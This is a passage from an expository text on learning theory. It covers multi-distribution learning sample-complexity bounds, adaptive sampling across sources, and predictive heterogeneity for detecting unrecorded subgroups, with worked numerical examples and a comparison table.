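| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

A researcher who tested only on Californians would not have noticed the decline in Texas. The number of columns may not be the only cause. Accuracy in Texas fell from 82.9% to 77.3% as the number of columns rose from 672 to 702, but the weaker penalty that let in those 30 columns also allowed larger weights on all the others. Aaronson and colleagues describe the result as an association. They compared the states one feature at a time and did not know which features the true rule uses, so they could not check the theorem's condition.

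The theorem also assumes that the same labelling rule holds in both places. When Aaronson and colleagues drop this assumption, λ reappears in the bound, so conflicting labelling rules remain a problem.

### One classifier for many sources

The VC inequality bounds only the average error over sources. In multi-distribution learning, the goal is instead to bring the error on the worst of k sources within ε of the lowest worst-source error that any classifier in the class achieves. Learning each source separately takes on the order of dk/ε² examples in total. If the learner can choose during training which sources to sample, the total falls to the order of (d + k)/ε².

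The case in which one classifier is perfect for all sources shows why sampling adaptively helps. Blum, Haghtalab, Procaccia and Qiao introduced this problem in 2017, with a method that works roughly as follows:

1. Train a classifier on an equal mix of all sources until its average error is at most ε/2. At most half of the sources can then have an error above ε.
2. Test the classifier on a small new sample from each source, and keep it for the sources where it does well.
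3. Repeat with the remaining sources until none are left.

Twenty sources take at most five rounds if the tests are accurate. Each round needs about as much training data as learning from a single source would, plus a small test for each remaining source. The total is of order (d + k)/ε, up to logarithmic factors. A learner that has to fix all the sample sizes in advance needs dk/ε, because any of the sources could be the difficult one.

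If no classifier is perfect, most methods treat learning as a game. One player chooses a classifier for the current mix of sources, and the other gives more weight to the sources where that classifier does badly. In *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023), Zhang, Zhan and colleagues proved that (d + k)/ε² examples are enough, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Peng reached nearly the same rate at about the same time in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023). Zhang and colleagues' method chooses at random among several classifiers for each prediction. They also proved that a learner restricted to a single classifier from the class can need dk/ε² examples.

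Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) later studied how often the learner has to adapt, in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*. They found that when some classifier is perfect, three rounds of sampling reduce the number of examples from dk/ε to about (d√k + k)/ε. With d = 100 and k = 100, this is a reduction by a factor of about nine, ignoring constants and logarithms. When no classifier is perfect, about √k rounds are enough to reach the optimal sample size. It is not known whether far fewer rounds would be enough, and Haghtalab and colleagues showed that current techniques cannot resolve this.

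Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, studied sources that share the same best classifier but have noisy labels. For a single source with a fixed noise level below 1/2, on the order of d/ε examples are enough, so one might hope for (d + k)/ε with k sources. They proved that this is impossible. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at every source, the learner needs at least on the order of

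d/ε + k × (the smaller of 1/ε² and d/ε).

The learner has to test whether its classifier is good enough on each source. Distinguishing an error rate of 25% from one of 26% takes on the order of 10,000 examples, and a good result on one source does not guarantee a good result on the next. The only alternative to this testing is to learn each source separately.

The table compares these results for d = 1,000, k = 20 and ε = 0.01, without constants and logarithms.

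| Situation | Order of the sample size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One perfect classifier, sources learned separately | dk/ε | 2,000,000 |
| One perfect classifier, adaptive sampling | (d + k)/ε | 102,000 |
| Same best classifier, a quarter of labels wrong | d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε) | 300,000 |
| No assumption about the labels, sources learned separately | dk/ε² | 200,000,000 |
| No assumption about the labels, adaptive sampling | (d + k)/ε² | 10,200,000 |

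If d were 10 instead of 1,000, the noisy case would need on the order of 20,000 examples, at least as many as learning each source separately would.

All these guarantees are relative to what the class can achieve. For schools with pass marks of 50 and 70 and evenly spread grades, a threshold of 60 minimizes the higher of the two schools' error rates, and it misclassifies about 10% of students at each. For the two clinics without the first measurement, no classifier has a worst-source error below 50%, however much data the learner collects. In such cases the learner needs different classifiers for different sources. Hanashiro and colleagues cite a result that if the sources follow a small number q of different rules, the sample size is of order (qd + k)/ε. If every source has its own rule, the advantage over learning them separately disappears.

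### Searching for subgroups that nobody recorded

Some methods use a limited class to search for subgroups in files without a source column. *Predictive Heterogeneity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measures how much a class of models would gain if it could treat subgroups separately. The measure is based on usable information, which is how much the inputs improve the best predictions that models in the class can make, measured by the logarithmic loss. Predictive heterogeneity is the largest gain in usable information from dividing the sample into a chosen number of groups. Liu and colleagues also bound the error of estimating it from a finite sample.

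In the file with the two clinics and both measurements, the result depends on the class. Logistic regression on the two measurements does no better than chance on the pooled data, because its best weights are zero, as they were for the four alternating clusters. Within each clinic, it can predict the diagnosis almost perfectly. Dividing the file by clinic therefore raises the usable information from 0 to 1 bit per patient, the maximum for a diagnosis with two equally common outcomes. If we add the product of the measurements as an input, logistic regression can predict every diagnosis from the pooled data, so the predictive heterogeneity falls to 0 even though the patients are the same.

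The measure therefore indicates whether a class of models would benefit from dividing the data, and the single population of carriers and non-carriers would give the same values. The result also depends on which divisions the search allows. Suppose coin tosses decide every diagnosis. If the search can use the diagnoses to form groups, it can put everyone who fits the rule "ill when the second measurement is positive" into one group and everyone else into another. A rule then fits each group perfectly, and the gain is again 1 bit, even though the data contain no real subgroups. Trying the division on new patients would reveal the problem, because nobody could assign them to a group before knowing their diagnosis.

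*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review of such methods, accordingly treats subgroups as a useful way to represent variation, not as proof that a population consists of separate natural types. It recommends specifying in advance which units may differ, what varies between them, how it varies, and what the analysis is meant to estimate or predict. For the two clinics, the unit is the clinic and the diagnostic rule varies, so comparing the inputs alone would answer the wrong question.
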